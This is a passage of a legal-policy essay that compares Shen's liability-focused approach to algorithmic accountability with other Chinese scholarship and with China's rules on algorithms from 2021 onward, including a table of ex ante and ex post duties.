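Accountability usually depends on somebody making a claim. Cui and Xia, who cite Shen, doubt that many victims will. People may not notice that an algorithm has harmed them, and those who do often let the matter drop. The few who sue know much less than the company and face judges who are uncomfortable with technical evidence. Cui and Xia's example is *Dehoyos v. Allstate*, an American case in which the plaintiffs said that an insurer's credit scoring discriminated against about five million black and Hispanic customers. The parties took years to reach a settlement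 worth millions of dollars. The insurer also agreed to let the plaintiffs' expert criticize and improve its future scoring models, so even in this case part of the remedy was access to the algorithm.

Weak claims also reduce deterrence. In the illustration above, suppose one lender could fix its program for ¥3 million and prevent ¥10 million of harm. If it expected to pay for all the harm, it would fix the program. If its victims recover only a fifth of their losses, it expects to pay ¥2 million and saves money by leaving the program unfixed.

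Compensation also cannot undo some harms, such as the deaths of passengers in a plane crash. Cui and Xia therefore want regulators to act first where harm could be widespread and irreversible, because regulators do not have to wait until someone has been harmed. They admit that regulators cost public money, may interfere too much, and cannot compensate anyone, so they would keep private lawsuits for individual cases.

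Shen anticipates some of this by allowing transparency an auxiliary role, which leaves room for a court to order disclosure when a claim depends on it. He also answers the worry that a focus on results will leave the technology unimproved, arguing that liability forces companies to improve it. His example is the American Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which he says led companies to keep improving software that protects children from online content. The example is a poor one because the statute deals with children's personal data, and its main duties, to post a privacy notice and obtain a parent's consent before collecting the data, apply in advance.

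Shen says he is not offering a complete scheme. He does not decide whether the developer or the user of an algorithm should pay, whether a victim must prove fault, what records a company must keep, or who should carry out audits, and these choices largely determine whether accountability works. He ends with the industrial accidents that transformed American law more than a century ago, and hopes algorithms will give today's lawyers a similar opportunity. He does not explore workers' compensation, which was part of how American states responded to those accidents. It paid injured workers without requiring them to prove that their employer was at fault. A similar scheme for algorithms would spare victims much of the argument about how the program went wrong, though they would still have to know that it had harmed them.

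### Chinese rules since 2019

Chinese lawmakers have since adopted both kinds of regulation. Wang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China*, describes a regime that developed gradually across several areas of law. Its most general rule on algorithms is Article 24 of the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), which took effect on 1 November 2021. The article, as translated in Prighter's *Rules for Handling Personal Information*, requires anyone who uses personal information for automated decisions to ensure "the transparency of decision-making and the fairness and justice of the results". It also forbids unreasonable differences in price. People must be able to avoid or refuse personalized marketing. If an automated decision significantly affects them, they can demand an explanation and refuse a decision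 made by a machine alone.

In September 2021 nine agencies issued guidance on algorithms in internet services. According to DigiChina's translation, *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021), companies should "take primary responsibility for the outcomes produced in applying algorithms". This is close to Shen's idea of accountability. But under the guidance, officials should also monitor algorithms, assess their risks, set up a filing system, and urge companies to disclose basic principles, objectives and decision standards.

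Four agencies turned much of this into binding rules for recommendation algorithms, which took effect on 1 March 2022. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) gives the full text in English. The rules cover programs that generate, rank, filter or personalize information for users, or that dispatch work. Services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people must file details, including the type of algorithm and a self-assessment, with the regulator within ten working days of launching, and must display their filing number. A company can launch before it files, so the filing is not a licence.

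| Duty | Source | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make automated decisions transparent | Personal Information Protection Law, Art. 24 | Ex ante |
| Avoid unreasonable price differences | Same law, Art. 24; 2022 rules, Art. 21 | Ex ante ban, with ex post enforcement |
| Offer a way out of personalization | Same law, Art. 24; 2022 rules, Art. 17 | Ex ante |
| Explain decisions with a major effect | Same law, Art. 24; 2022 rules, Art. 17 | After the decision, even if nobody has proved harm |
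| Allow people to refuse a purely automated decision | Same law, Art. 24 | Ex ante or ex post, depending on when the person objects |
| Take responsibility for outcomes | 2021 guidance, item 4 | Ex post |
| Monitor and assess risks | 2021 guidance, items 7 and 8; 2022 rules, Arts. 8, 27 and 28 | Mostly ex ante, and continuing during use |
| Publish basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms | 2021 guidance, item 13; 2022 rules, Art. 16 | Ex ante |
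| File details with the regulator | 2021 guidance, item 9; 2022 rules, Art. 24 | Ex ante |
| Preserve network records | 2022 rules, Art. 28 | Ex ante, for later inspection |
| Handle complaints, bear liability and face penalties | 2022 rules, Arts. 17, 22 and 31 | Ex post |

Most of these duties apply before harm occurs, so Chinese law has not followed the order of priority that Shen recommended. It has not adopted the principle he criticized either, because none of these provisions makes companies publish their source code. Article 29 of the 2022 rules requires the people who inspect algorithms to keep trade secrets and personal information confidential. This amounts to disclosure to a few people, an option Shen had dismissed in a sentence. None of this shows that Shen influenced the drafters. Many Chinese scholars were making similar proposals, and the rules also pursue aims that he does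 not discuss in the article, such as spreading "positive energy", the official term for uplifting content.

An points out that a draft of the 2022 rules required transparency where the final version only "encourages" it, and takes this as a sign of official doubt. That change was made in Article 12, on making rankings and recommendations easier to understand, but Article 16 still requires companies to publish an outline of how their algorithms work. The final version also dropped a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags", so the drafters weakened a rule about results as well as one about transparency.

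Some ex ante duties help establish responsibility later. Cui and Xia say that filing preserves evidence and identifies who is responsible for an algorithm before any dispute begins. They warn that it could become a formality, because companies write their own filings, officials check little more than the form, and algorithms change after filing. They want officials to examine the substance and require new filings when an algorithm changes.

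The Personal Information Protection Law goes further than Shen did on the problem of proof. Platforms must assess the impact of their algorithms in advance and are liable for the results, according to China Justice Observer's *How Does China Address Platform Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-Making?* (2021). Under Article 69, a company that infringes people's rights in their personal information and causes damage must pay compensation unless it can prove it was not at fault. Victims still have to discover the infringement and show the damage, but they no longer have to prove what the company did wrong inside a system that only the company can see.

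The enforcement provisions in the 2022 rules are weaker. For breaches that no higher law covers, the rules provide for fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and only if the company refuses to correct the problem or the circumstances are grave. Such a fine would matter little to a large platform, though an order to suspend updates could hurt it much more. Courts have also had trouble with the right to an explanation. Liu Binhua and Zhao Chenchen, writing from a district court in Shanghai, say in *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查* (2024) that the right is vague and that judges lack clear rules for applying it. They propose that judges first decide whether a decision had a major effect, and then how much explanation the setting calls for.

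The Internet Society of China, an industry group, also issued *互联网平台企业推荐算法管理规范* (2025), a standard for how platforms manage recommendation algorithms, which took effect on 24 December 2025. Standards of this type are voluntary, so it only supplements the legal duties.

### When the government uses the algorithm

The traditional case for transparency, which Shen discounts, is strongest when the state itself uses the algorithm. Zhang Qingbo's *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应* (2025), published in the same journal as Shen's article, examines officials' use of automated systems to regulate and punish people. Zhang does not cite Shen, but rejects heavy reliance on review after the event because it would produce more disputes, might not restore what a person had lost, and would leave the decision to courts or review bodies that may defer to the agency on technical matters.

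Zhang would therefore control these systems in advance, starting by barring machines from ordering detention or making decisions that call for discretion. Independent experts would regularly audit the data, test the programs and publish their reports. Under Zhang's proposal, before an agency makes an automated decision against somebody, the system would send that person a plain-language explanation of the factors it used, their weights, and how they led to the proposed result. Article 24 gives people a right to an explanation only when a decision has a major effect. Zhang argues that agencies owe one for every unfavourable decision, because Chinese administrative law already requires them to give reasons for penalties and refused permits, and automating a decision should not remove that duty.

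Zhang accepts that unreadable technical material gives people no insight, which is close to Shen's view of source code. They differ over what to do about systems that nobody can explain. Shen would let an agency use such a system but hold it responsible for the results. Zhang points to Finland, where officials must write the rules for automated decisions themselves, without machine learning, and publish a description of them. This avoids unexplainable systems but gives up any accuracy machine learning might have added. Zhang does not estimate that loss, or the cost of so many audits and reports. But the case for accepting both is stronger for a government agency than for a shopping app, because an agency can fine people or close their businesses, and they cannot switch to another one. Zhang also wants agencies to keep tamper-proof records of every automated step so that officials can correct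 mistakes and people can challenge them, and Shen's audits would need the same records.
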